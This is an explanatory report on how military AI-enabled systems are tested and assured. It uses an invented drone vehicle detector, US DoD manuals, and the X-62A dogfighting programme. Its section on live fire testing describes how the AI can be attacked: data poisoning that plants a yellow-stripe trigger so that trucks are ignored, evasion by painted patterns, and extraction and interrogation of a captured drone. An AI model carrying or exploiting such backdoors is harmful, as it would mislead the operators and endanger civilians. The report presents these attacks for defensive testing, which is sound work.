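# Testing, evaluation, verification and validation of military AI: what it assures and what it cannot

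## What is TEVV, and what does "reliable" mean?

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are the activities that produce and judge evidence about how a system behaves. Armed forces used them on aircraft and missiles long before AI, and now also use them on AI-enabled systems, which are weapons, vehicles, sensors or software tools with at least one function that depends on an AI model. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) had counted 378 uses of AI across its organisations by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The uses examined in the report include automatic target recognition. Most published rules and handbooks on testing such systems are American, with a smaller British and NATO literature, and little is public about how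 other armed forces use the same terms.

An invented system makes the terms easier to follow. A small reconnaissance drone carries a camera, and a model on board draws a box around anything in the video that it classifies as a military vehicle. An operator on the ground looks at each box and decides whether to report the sighting to a commander, who may order a strike based on it. All figures given for this system are also invented. The most similar real project is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

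### The four activities

Testing means running the detector and recording what it does. Evaluation means comparing that record with what people expected or needed, to inform a decision. For example, testers might fly the drone over a training ground and log every box the detector draws, then evaluate the log and conclude that the detector misses too many trucks at dusk. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of US Air Force practice, makes the same distinction.

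Verification checks a system against its written specification, and validation checks it against the real need in its intended use. A system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the contract for the vehicle detector lists the vehicles that count as military (tanks, armoured carriers, army trucks) and requires the detector to find at least 90 of every 100 in daylight. In testing it finds 93, so it passes verification. But the brigade that receives it faces an armed group that moves in civilian pickups with machine guns bolted to the bed, and pickups are not on the list. Farmers in the same district drive surplus army trucks, which the list includes. The detector therefore misses most of the fighters' vehicles and flags the farmers' trucks as military. It fails validation, and further checks against the contract would not have revealed the problem.

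Official usage is messier than this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) takes its definitions from rules on simulation, where verifying a model means determining that it matches its developer's description and specifications, and validating it means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the examples they use to tune a model while building it, so a military buyer can learn very little about validation in the Department's sense from a developer's good "validation score". The US standards institute, NIST, is still inviting comment on its map of the concepts, in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, and on the definitions themselves, in a separate draft framework.

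### From testing to fielding

Developmental testing happens while engineers design and build a system. It finds faults and measures performance against requirements. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can manage, and the testers judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. In a developmental test of the vehicle detector, an engineer might feed it stored images and count the misses. In an operational test, a tired corporal might fly the drone in wind and drizzle while testers record whether the commander received a correct sighting in time to use it.

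The US Air Force has traditionally put aircraft through developmental testing and then operational testing. According to the National Academies, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes both is cleared for fielding. This sequence works for a machine whose design eventually stabilizes, but developers retrain AI models as conditions change, and each new version needs retesting. The National Academies committee concluded that processes that had served the Air Force well for some 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI.

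Passing a test does not by itself put a system into service. Assurance is the whole process of establishing justified confidence in a system, and testing supplies evidence for it. Engineers sometimes set out the resulting argument as an assurance case. Certification is a narrower, formal finding that the system meets a particular standard, for example on safety or security. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, the programme manager must obtain the required certifications. The fielding authority, an official or commander, decides whether to put the system into service and accepts the remaining risk. That person can reasonably accept a system with mediocre results if the existing method is worse.

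Maven shows that AI models can be tested and accepted without formal requirements for how well they must perform. According to the National Academies, Maven's team tested each model on data that the vendor had never seen, then ran integration tests and live flights. Acceptance rested mainly on the team and the users agreeing that the models did well enough under operational conditions.

### Reliability, accuracy, safety and trustworthiness

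Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. The international standard that NIST cites in its AI Risk Management Framework likewise speaks of performance for a given time interval and "under given conditions". In symbols:

*R*(*n*, *c*) = P(no failure in *n* uses, given conditions *c*)

The number has no meaning without *c*. Suppose the vehicle detector classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly by day and 80 per cent at dusk. If nine-tenths of the vehicles in the test appear by day, its average accuracy is about 96 per cent. For a unit that meets half its vehicles at dusk, the same software will average 89 per cent. The number of uses matters too. If errors were independent, a detector that is right 98 per cent of the time would have only a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50)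 of classifying fifty vehicles without a mistake. But similar scenes tend to produce the same mistake, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

Engineers usually express the reliability of hardware as a mean time between failures. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that this measure will typically not be enough for machine learning. Software does not wear out, and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in timing and size.

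Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that were right on a particular dataset. It describes answers already given, whereas reliability is a claim about future use. Accuracy also lumps together two kinds of mistake that matter to different people. Suppose testers show the detector 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles (100) | 90 | 10 |
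| Civilian vehicles (900) | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of real military vehicles that the detector flags (90 out of 100, or 90 per cent). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (90 out of 135, or 67 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags (45 out of 900, or 5 per cent). Its accuracy is 94.5 per cent, but a detector that never flagged anything would still score 90 per cent. The Department of Defense makes the same point with the example of a program that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is useless despite being 99.99999 per cent accurate.

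Precision also depends on how common military vehicles are. Suppose the detector is used in a district where only one vehicle in a hundred is military, with the same recall and false positive rate. Among 10,000 vehicles, it now flags 90 military ones and 495 civilian ones. Precision drops to 15 per cent, and about five in six boxes on the operator's screen are wrong. The mix of vehicles in the test is the most important condition for a developer to report with a precision figure.

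Safety concerns harm, and a reliable system can be unsafe. A detector that flags every surplus army truck because its contract lists army trucks is reliable by that contract, but it endangers the driver. One whose software fails before every take-off is unreliable, yet hurts nobody directly. Whether a system counts as safe also depends on whose harm is considered. The Department of Defense's manual illustrates system safety with examples of harm to users, equipment and other systems, but not to civilians. A separate US directive on autonomous weapons requires reviewers to confirm that a design accounts for risk to non-targets, but the hypothetical detector would probably fall outside that review because it does not select or engage targets without a human.

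Trustworthiness is broader still. It means that a system, and the people answerable for it, deserve trust, and reliability is one part of that. Trust also differs from reliance, since an operator who has nothing better may rely on the detector all day without trusting it.

### The Pentagon's "reliable"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is "reliable". *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* commits the department to AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", whose safety, security and effectiveness will be "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" throughout the system's life.

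The restriction to defined uses is the valuable part of the principle. A detector's good results in spotting vehicles by day do not support using it to spot people at night, and the principle makes that a matter of policy as well as statistics. But the principle sets no required probability of success, so a detector that finds six vehicles in ten can satisfy it if someone has defined the use and carried out the testing and assurance. *The UK's AI Principles* comes closer to the engineering sense, defining reliability as the ability to perform intended functions consistently within defined operational parameters. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that the Pentagon adapt its term "reliable" to NIST's "reliability".

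The 2020 principles still stand. A January 2026 strategy put speed of adoption first, but in October the GAO still described the department's approach to responsible AI as implementing those principles. However, Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials themselves say AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

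### Why a learned model is harder to test

A programmer writes the rules for hand-written software, and a tester can read them. The tester groups the inputs that the rules treat alike, tries a few from each group, and carefully tests the boundaries between groups. Nobody can test a large program exhaustively this way, but the tester can use the rules to choose which inputs to try. Some AI consists of such rules, and the Department of Defense regards it as just software for testing purposes.

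Engineers built the vehicle detector by training a model on thousands of labelled images, called training data, rather than by writing rules. A learning algorithm adjusted the model's parameters until its outputs matched the labels well enough. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a tester generally cannot read a straightforward meaning from them. Training can also involve chance, and the Department of Defense tells testers to allow for the possibility that repeating it on the same inputs will produce a different model.

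The specification is incomplete as well. No one can define a military truck in terms of pixels, so the labelled images stand in for a definition. The National Academies want such data to be sound, meaning that each image is a legitimate example of what the model will meet, and complete, meaning that the images cover every potential input. Careful collection and labelling can bring the data much closer to soundness, but completeness is out of reach because rare events are hard to photograph and events that have not yet happened can only be simulated. If the training images include no truck half buried in snow, the detector will still produce an output when it meets one, even if neither the contract nor the data settles what that output should be.

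A learned model's errors are hard to anticipate. Testers of physical systems try a spread of conditions and assume that behaviour between two tested points lies somewhere between the two results. An aircraft that flies well at 3,000 metres and at 5,000 will very likely fly well at 4,000. Where behaviour does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, testers can use physics to predict it. For most machine learning, the Department of Defense points out, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. A small change in an image can flip the output, and failures may be scattered across normal conditions instead of confined to the extremes. Standard test designs therefore tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is, so even when the average result is good, testers also have to search deliberately for the worst cases.

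### Who wants confidence in the detector

In a memorandum reaffirming its principles, the Department of Defense (2021) says it hopes to build confidence among end users, warfighters and the American public. The same evidence would not satisfy all of them.

The developer needs to know which vehicles the detector gets wrong, in what light and from what angle, to fix it and meet the contract. An average score is little use for that. The operator needs to know how often a box is right in today's weather and terrain, and what it looks like when the detector is going wrong. A commander deciding whether to act on a sighting also cares about precision, but cares at least as much about recall, because the detector may have missed vehicles on a road that shows no boxes. A commander who is also the fielding authority needs to know whether the drone with the detector does better than the existing method,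 a drone with a person watching the video.

A legislature seldom needs details such as a system's recall at dusk, but it does need to know whether the tests were adequate, who ran them, and whether the armed forces followed their own rules. A 2024 US Senate committee report called for a review along these lines, covering how the Pentagon implements and oversees its guidance on responsible AI, and GAO produced its report in response.

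Affected people bear the consequences of the detector without operating it. They include nearby troops and, above all, civilians such as the farmer in the surplus army truck. The overall false positive rate of 5 per cent does not help him much because it averages over hatchbacks and buses that look nothing like his truck. He would need to know the rate for trucks like his, what the operator checks before passing on a sighting, what a commander may do with that sighting, and who answers for a mistake.

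## How is a military AI system tested, step by step?

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing and live fire testing. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as late as July 2026 and still includes the manual, with no change recorded. The manual is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, as the vehicle detector did. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

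Several advisory documents supplement the manual. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four test frameworks in May 2024. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes them as covering the model and its data, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and representative missions against realistic adversaries. Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed in 2025, one for AI-enabled systems in February and one for autonomous systems in September. Together, these documents give roughly the following sequence for the detector.

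| Step | What testers look at | Who does the work | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test strategy | Whether each requirement is testable | Programme manager and integrated test team | What to put in the contract |
| Data | Whether the images are correct and resemble the place of use | Developer's data scientists and government testers | Train now, or collect more |
| Model alone | Recall, precision and worst errors | Developer, then government testers | Retrain, or install in the drone |
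| Model in the drone | Losses from new hardware, delays, faulty connections | Developer and developmental testers | Whether the system is ready for operational test |
| Operator and detector | Speed, workload, grasp of the detector's limits | Testers with ordinary soldiers | Changes to the screen or the training |
| Operational test | Success on missions, and resistance to attack | Operational test agency and live fire testers | Whether to field |
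| Retest | What a new version does worse | Testers retained after fielding | Keep it, or go back to the old one |

In practice the steps loop. A fault that appears in the air may send everyone back to the images.

### Requirements and the test strategy

If the brigade asks for a detector that "reliably finds enemy vehicles", nobody can test that requirement until someone specifies which vehicles it must find, from what height and in what light, and how many mistakes are tolerable. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense wants testers to be present when others write the requirements, and to ask whether any affordable test programme could produce the evidence needed. If a tester had asked the brigade at this stage what the armed group drives, the pickups might have been on the list of vehicles.

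The programme manager and an integrated test team turn the requirements into a test strategy. The manual requires the team to include experts in AI and data. The strategy must name the measures for the model, including at least accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will build and maintain their datasets. It must also set out plans for simulation, testing operators with the system, safety, and monitoring in service. The amount of testing depends on the risk, so a detector that sorts archived video would get less than one whose detections can lead to a strike.

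The contract matters more for an AI system than for a radio or a truck, because testers need the training images, the model's parameters and the developer's training settings, and a vendor may regard all of these as its property. Under the manual, test organisations therefore advise on the contract's terms for access. Without such terms, they may face a situation the Department describes in the guidebook, where the government can neither examine a model nor feed it chosen inputs, and has to infer the model's weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole machine.

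### Four sets of data

The developer of the vehicle detector starts with 20,000 labelled images from drone video. In the manual, the Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset. The model learns from training data. The developer uses validation data, drawn from the same population, to check progress and tune settings such as the number of layers in the network. The developer and the testers share test data so that both measure what the finished model can do on the same images. The testers also keep independent test data, which have no items in common with the other sets and which the developer never sees.

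Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, according to the guidebook. Here that might mean 14,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for the shared test set. The independent set would ideally come from another source, such as flights the test agency arranged over the brigade's own district.

Secrecy matters even when the developer is honest, because picking the version that scores best on known test images inflates the reported score. Suppose the developer builds 40 versions of the detector, each of which would find 90 per cent of military vehicles in the long run, and scores them all on the same 1,000 vehicles. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 40 would score about 92 per cent on average, so a developer who reported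 that score would overstate the detection rate by about two points. A developer who studies the missed vehicles and adjusts the model to catch them will inflate the score further, and this inflation disappears on fresh images.

An independent set can have "no item in common" with the training data and still be too similar to it. Consecutive video frames, for example, are different images, but they show the same truck from almost the same angle. If a random draw puts one frame in the training data and the next in the independent set, the detector is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the images from a flight, or from a district, in the same set. It also helps that the manual requires the independent set to represent operations, mix familiar scenes with unfamiliar ones, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The set may include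 synthetic images.

The programme manager also has to appoint a trusted agent, together with the test organisations, to help build and maintain the test data. The Department expects the independent test set to grow more comprehensive over time. The added data also helps make up for what the developer learns about the set, since every failure that testers report in detail reveals part of it.

Checking the data is a separate task, which the guidebook on AI-enabled systems places before any test of the model. Verifying the data means checking that the images are clean, correctly labelled and free of tampering, while validating it means checking that they suit the mission. A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes, and too few without them, reports giraffes that are not there, an error nicknamed "giraffing". A detector trained almost entirely on pictures of military trucks could likewise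 report trucks in empty fields.

A developer with too few images of trucks in snow might generate synthetic ones by computer, but the detector might then learn patterns in the rendering instead of what a truck looks like. The Department of Defense suggests comparing the statistical structure of real and synthetic images, then checking whether the model performs differently on each. The Department required synthetic data to be verified, validated and accredited, but had issued no official guidance on how to do this when the guidebook came out.

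From this stage on, two short documents accompany the detector. A data card records where the images came from, who labelled them and how, and what the developer did to them afterwards. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its measured performance in various conditions and its known limits. The detector's data card might show that all the video came from two desert ranges between April and September, in which case a tester would know to try mud and snow. Because developers write the cards, testers do better to use them to decide what to check than to accept them as established findings.

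### Testing the model alone

With the data settled, testers feed images to the model and count. Recall and precision do most of the work, but someone has to decide how to trade them. The detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score and draws a box above some threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer false boxes and more missed vehicles. Developers often fold both into one figure, the F1 score:

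F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 90 per cent recall and 67 per cent precision has the same F1 score, 0.77, as one with 67 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision. The second misses a third of the military vehicles but seldom flags a farmer. The Department warns in the guidebook that decision makers usually prefer one such system to the other, and it makes testers responsible for checking that the training goal reflects what users value.

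To find the model's worst errors, testers also need ways of choosing inputs. The manual names three techniques, all borrowed from software testing.

Combinatorial testing covers combinations of conditions systematically. Suppose the testers describe each scene by vehicle type (eight), background (six), light (five), height (five) and weather (four). That makes 4,800 combinations, too many to fly. But if most failures come from two conditions acting together, the testers need only include every pair at least once. Eight vehicle types and six backgrounds make 48 pairs, so the testers need at least 48 scenes, and a well-designed set needs few more.

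*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that the method's success depends on how well testers model those conditions. If nobody lists mud on the vehicles as a condition, no scene will test for it. A system that answers correctly in one scene may also still fail in another that fits the same description.

Differential testing compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of error. The testers might run the new detector and a rival company's detector over 100,000 unlabelled frames. If the two disagree on 1,200, an analyst only needs to check those. This saves much of the labelling, but it cannot find mistakes that both detectors make, and detectors trained on similar footage tend to share mistakes.

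Fuzz testing feeds software random and unexpected inputs. For the detector, a program could generate thousands of damaged frames, some with half the picture black, some with colours swapped, and some with static from a failing radio link. Testers then check whether the software crashes, freezes or draws boxes on the static. Engineers devised fuzzing to find crashes and security holes, and *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* describes its extension to testing the robustness of learned models.

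The guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds a more directed kind of search, in which each result determines the next test. For example, a program starts with a picture of a truck that the detector recognises, darkens or tilts it slightly, and keeps making whichever changes lower the detector's confidence until the detector no longer finds the truck. This can reveal failures under conditions that fall between those in an ordinary test plan. According to the Department of Defense, all the available tools for this kind of search assume that testers have an accredited simulation.

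### Putting the model in the drone

The Department's manual requires tests of the model inside the system, but lists tests of the model alone as things that testing "may include". This emphasis is sensible because the detector on the drone often differs slightly from the one the developer measured. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small processor, which could lower its recall from 90 to 84 per cent. The drone's camera may also produce grainier pictures than those in the training set, and a bounding box that appears two seconds late may mark a stretch of road that the target has already left.

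Integration usually happens in stages. The model runs first in a fully digital simulation of the drone, then with some real hardware connected to the simulation, then in a prototype, and finally in a near-production version. Each stage is more realistic, slower and more expensive than the one before. The CDAO framework for this step recommends adding components a few at a time and testing after each addition, since a fault is much easier to trace when only a few things have changed. It calls for tests of functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability.

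Much of this work combines live, virtual and constructive testing. In a live test, real people use real equipment, as when the corporal flies the drone over parked trucks. In a virtual test, a real person uses simulated equipment, so the corporal watches computer-generated video on the usual screen. A constructive test simulates the people as well. A computer might run 10,000 missions overnight, simulating the drone, the convoy and the corporal.

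Testers can combine all three. The corporal flies a real drone over an empty range while a computer inserts a simulated convoy into the video, a pilot in a simulator flies a second drone nearby, and a constructive enemy force reacts to both. The manual calls for simulation above all where conditions are rare or dangerous. Testers can use it, for example, to learn how smoke affects the detector without flying a drone into live anti-aircraft fire.

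It is less clear how far simulation results can be trusted. The guidebook's questions for a simulation include whether it reproduces realistic sensor inputs, the timing of sensors and model, and the randomness of the real environment. Realistic inputs are hard to produce for a camera-based detector, because small differences between rendered and real pixels can change its output. In its summary of the CDAO frameworks, the Department of Defense says that simulations "are not yet ready for mission-informed testing" of AI, and that a simulation accredited for conventional systems will probably need accrediting again. The manual therefore depends heavily on a tool that the Department itself considers immature. GAO found that elsewhere in the Pentagon, the testing policies covering most weapons spending largely omitted leading practices such as iterative testing and digital twins, which are detailed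 virtual copies of a system.

### The operator and the detector together

A detector that works well on its own can still perform poorly when an operator uses it. The manual requires testers to examine how quickly the system responds, how often it does things nobody asked for, how usable it is, and how good its instructions are. They must also examine whether users can predict what it will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice and react when it behaves strangely.

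The CDAO framework on human-systems integration breaks this into 13 concepts and arranges them along a military model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. Some are easy to measure. To test awareness of the detector's limits, a tester could pause the video before a dusk scene and ask the corporal whether the detector will find the truck under the trees. Workload should be measured in busy periods as well as quiet ones, so the tester might add a second drone and an impatient commander on the radio. For judging the training, the framework calls for representative soldiers and specifically rules out engineers, contractors and "golden" crews.

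CDAO found no established measures for judging the explanations a system gives of its own output, or for emergent behaviour, the unplanned behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact. For emergent behaviour, it recommends free play, in which the operators, drones and opposing force act without a script and testers follow up anything unusual.

### Operational test and deliberate attack

For the operational test, the service's operational test agency has the brigade's soldiers fly missions over terrain resembling their district, while opposing troops hide vehicles under nets and set out decoys. The agency still records recall and precision, but cares most about the sightings that reach the commander. It sends its report to the people who decide whether to field the system.

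Before that, the agency has to say what would count as enough testing. The Department of Defense requires it to define criteria for adequacy and offers two examples. One measures how similar the test data are to the training data. Very similar data only show that the detector can repeat what it learned, while data with nothing in common with the training set may make it fail without telling anyone much about the mission. The other compares the combinations of features in the test data with those in the place of use. A simple version looks like this:

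gap = |*E* − *T*| / |*E*|

Here *E* is the set of pairs of conditions that occur in the brigade's district, *T* is the set of pairs in the test data, and the numerator is the number of pairs that occur in the district but not in the test data. If the district has 120 such pairs and the test data include 96 of them, the gap is 20 per cent, and one of the missing pairs might be "pickup" with "dusk". Testers can use the missing pairs to decide where to fly next. But they have to know *E*, and an enemy can change it by driving different vehicles. The Department sets no acceptable value for either measure. In its later guidebook, it describes measures of similarity between datasets as research topics and says that measures of fit to the operating environment are generally lacking, so expert judgement will probably be needed until later tests produce results.

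Live fire testing must include attacks aimed at the AI itself. The manual names data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation.

Poisoning corrupts the training data. An intruder at the labelling company might add a few hundred pictures of army trucks with a yellow stripe, all labelled civilian. The finished detector would then ignore any truck with a yellow stripe but otherwise perform normally, so the fault would not show in its average scores. Testers can plant such pictures in a copy of the training data to see whether the developer's checks catch them. They need to do this early, because once the detector is in the air the only remedy may be to retrain it.

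Evasion manipulates the model's input without changing the model. Testers might paint patterns on a truck or drape it in netting until the detector classifies it as a shed. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes extraction as an adversary querying a system to reverse-engineer sensitive information, such as what the training images contained. The manual's own glossary defines extraction only as retrieving information from data with AI, which doesn't really describe an attack. Interrogation means querying a system for information more generally. For example, an enemy who captured one of the drones could show it thousands of pictures to learn which vehicles it misses.

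The manual sets no minimum number of attacks and no pass mark. A programme could comply after a week of attacks by a skilled team or after an afternoon with a standard toolkit. The Pentagon has since added to its security rules with a manual on cyber developmental testing, issued in February 2026.

### Testing again after changes

Six months after fielding, the developer adds pickups to the training data and sends a new version. It finds 85 per cent of armed pickups, up from 20 per cent with the old version. But its recall on armoured carriers has dropped from 92 per cent to 81. Retraining adjusts the whole model at once, so improving its performance on some targets can worsen it on others. Testers therefore have to repeat old tests, which engineers call regression testing, as well as run new ones. The Department of Defense wants regression testing to cover the worst cases as well as the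 average.

Changes can also come from outside, such as a new camera, a new season or a new enemy tactic. The manual requires the programme manager to decide in advance which changes will trigger fresh operational testing, but does not specify how large a change has to be. It also requires test organisations to support ways of returning to an earlier version if the new one does not work properly. The programme has to keep its test team, simulations and independent data after fielding, when an ordinary programme would have shut much of that down. The guidebook says all this is likely to cost more and take longer. It also suggests introducing a system in phases, so that one company might use the new detector for a month before the whole brigade does.

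### A real programme: the X-62A

If the reconnaissance drone flew itself, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) would also apply. It covers systems that act physically and independently, and excludes decision aids such as the vehicle detector. According to the guidebook, when no human is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. It recommends methods such as trying the software on a stand-in vehicle (a surrogate platform), using software that monitors the system and intervenes during operation, and installing instruments that record what the machine perceived and decided as well as what it did.

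The best-known programme of this kind predates the guidebook. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to know whether software could fly a fighter in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. In August 2020 it held a contest in simulation, and the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The result was weak evidence of how the program would perform in a real aircraft, because it had perfect information about its opponent's position and nobody could get hurt.

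For the live tests, DARPA worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so its controls can imitate other aircraft, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Machine-learning software first flew the aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but said some results differed from those in simulation.

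By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The tests started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones and head-on passes, with the aircraft closing to within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

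The results are impressive as developmental testing, which in the Air Force centres on flight safety, according to the National Academies. The X-62A flights showed that learned software could manoeuvre close to another aircraft under supervision without an accident, but not that it would win fights or be safe with nobody on board. The software also changed by an average of some 5,000 lines between flights, so the 21 flights were not 21 trials of one system. A success in January was partly due to code that had been replaced by September. The programme also relied on reinforcement learning, which Manual 5000.101 leaves out.

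Testing has since moved to other aircraft. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times under the control of Helsing's software, with a safety pilot on board. On the last flight the aircraft flew a practice long-range engagement against another real Gripen. The US Air Force's two prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. They have no cockpit, so there is no safety pilot on board to take over.

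## How much reliability can a given number of trials show?

Suppose testers park a military truck in the brigade's district, fly the drone past and record whether the detector finds the truck. They repeat this with trucks in other places, and the detector never misses. The strength of the claim they can make depends on the number of flights. The figures below assume that test conditions match those of use, with the same mix of vehicles, light and weather. Often they do not (engineers call the difference distribution shift), so the figures are a best case.

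### Trials without a failure

Let *R* be the probability that the detector finds the truck on one flight. If the flights are independent, the probability that it succeeds on all *n* of them is *R* to the power of *n*. A mediocre detector can get through a short test by luck. With a reliability of 0.9, it has a 35 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. Testers therefore choose a confidence level *C*, usually 95 per cent, and make the test long enough that a detector with reliability *R* or worse would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

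*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. The rule of three approximates the number needed. When the failure rate *p* is small, ln(*R*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so testers need about 3/*p* trials. Conversely, after *n* trials without a failure, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

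The last column comes from the probability of at most one failure, which is *R*ⁿ + *nR*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *R*). When this is set to 0.05, allowing a single miss raises the number of trials needed by nearly 60 per cent. Testers have to decide in advance how many misses to allow. If they plan 29 flights but fly 17 more after one miss to reach 46, a detector with a reliability of 0.9 will pass about 7 per cent of the time instead of 5. If the developer retrains the model after the miss, the count strictly speaking restarts at zero, because the earlier flights tested a different model.

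The 95 per cent is a property of the test. The chance that this particular detector is reliable enough may differ, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

Even good detectors will often fail a test that allows no misses. A detector that finds 93 trucks in 100 has only a 12 per cent chance of finding 29 in a row. Testers need more trials when a detector's true performance is closer to the requirement. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that this detector beats 0.9, they need about 600 trials and can allow up to 47 misses.

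A trial also has to be a complete use of the system. Where errors accumulate over many steps, a thousand successful steps are weaker evidence of mission reliability than a thousand successful missions.

### A thousand images can be worth 169

A test on 1,000 images can be weaker evidence than one with 299 flights if many of the images come from the same flight. Suppose they come from 20 flights, 50 from each. Images from one flight share the same haze and sun angle, and often the same truck, so a detector that misses the truck in one image will probably miss it in others. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a flight are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

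If each result has variance σ², the average of *n* independent results has variance σ²/*n*. When the images come in clusters of *m*, each result also has a covariance of ρσ² with the *m* − 1 others in its cluster. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, so the images carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 images, clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of images is 1,000/5.9, or about 169. If the detector made no mistakes, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 0.3 per cent for 1,000 independent images, but below about 1.8 per cent for 169.

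Taking more frames from the same flights hardly helps, because at this correlation 20 flights can never be worth more than 200 independent images. Spreading the same 1,000 images over 200 flights, five from each, raises the effective number to 714. A report that gives only the number of images therefore omits the more important figure, the number of flights.

### Rare targets

Precision, as seen earlier, falls when military vehicles are rare. For a new version of the detector, with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.02, it depends on the share *s* of vehicles that are military:

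precision = 0.95*s* / (0.95*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*))

When half the vehicles are military, precision is 0.475/0.485, or about 98 per cent. When 1 per cent are military, it falls to 0.0095/0.0293, or about 32 per cent.

Rarity also increases the amount of filming a test needs. If testers film 1,000 vehicles in a district where 1 per cent are military, they get about ten military ones. If the system finds all ten, the test shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that recall is above 74 per cent. Collecting 299 military vehicles this way would mean filming about 30,000 vehicles. Testers therefore usually add military vehicles to the test. The resulting recall and false positive rate can apply to the district if the test vehicles of each kind are typical of those found there, but testers have to recalculate precision with the formula.

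If the commander wants nine boxes in ten to be correct where only 1 per cent of vehicles are military, the false positive rate has to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Showing that it has done so requires testing the system on nearly 3,000 civilian vehicles without one false alarm. The vehicles have to be independent, so fifty frames of the same hatchback do not count as fifty vehicles.

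### The limits of testing for very high reliability

A detector that finds nine trucks in ten may be good enough for reconnaissance, and testers can check that rate in a few weeks. Some failures must be much rarer. Suppose the brigade flies 2,000 missions a year and wants detector errors to contribute to a strike on civilians less than once in ten years, or once in 20,000 missions. By the rule of three, the testers need 60,000 missions without such an error, which would take the brigade 30 years.

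Researchers on aircraft and other safety-critical software met this problem long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once. Even then, a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

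Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers find and fix faults. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The common faults show up early, and testing seldom triggers the rare ones that remain.

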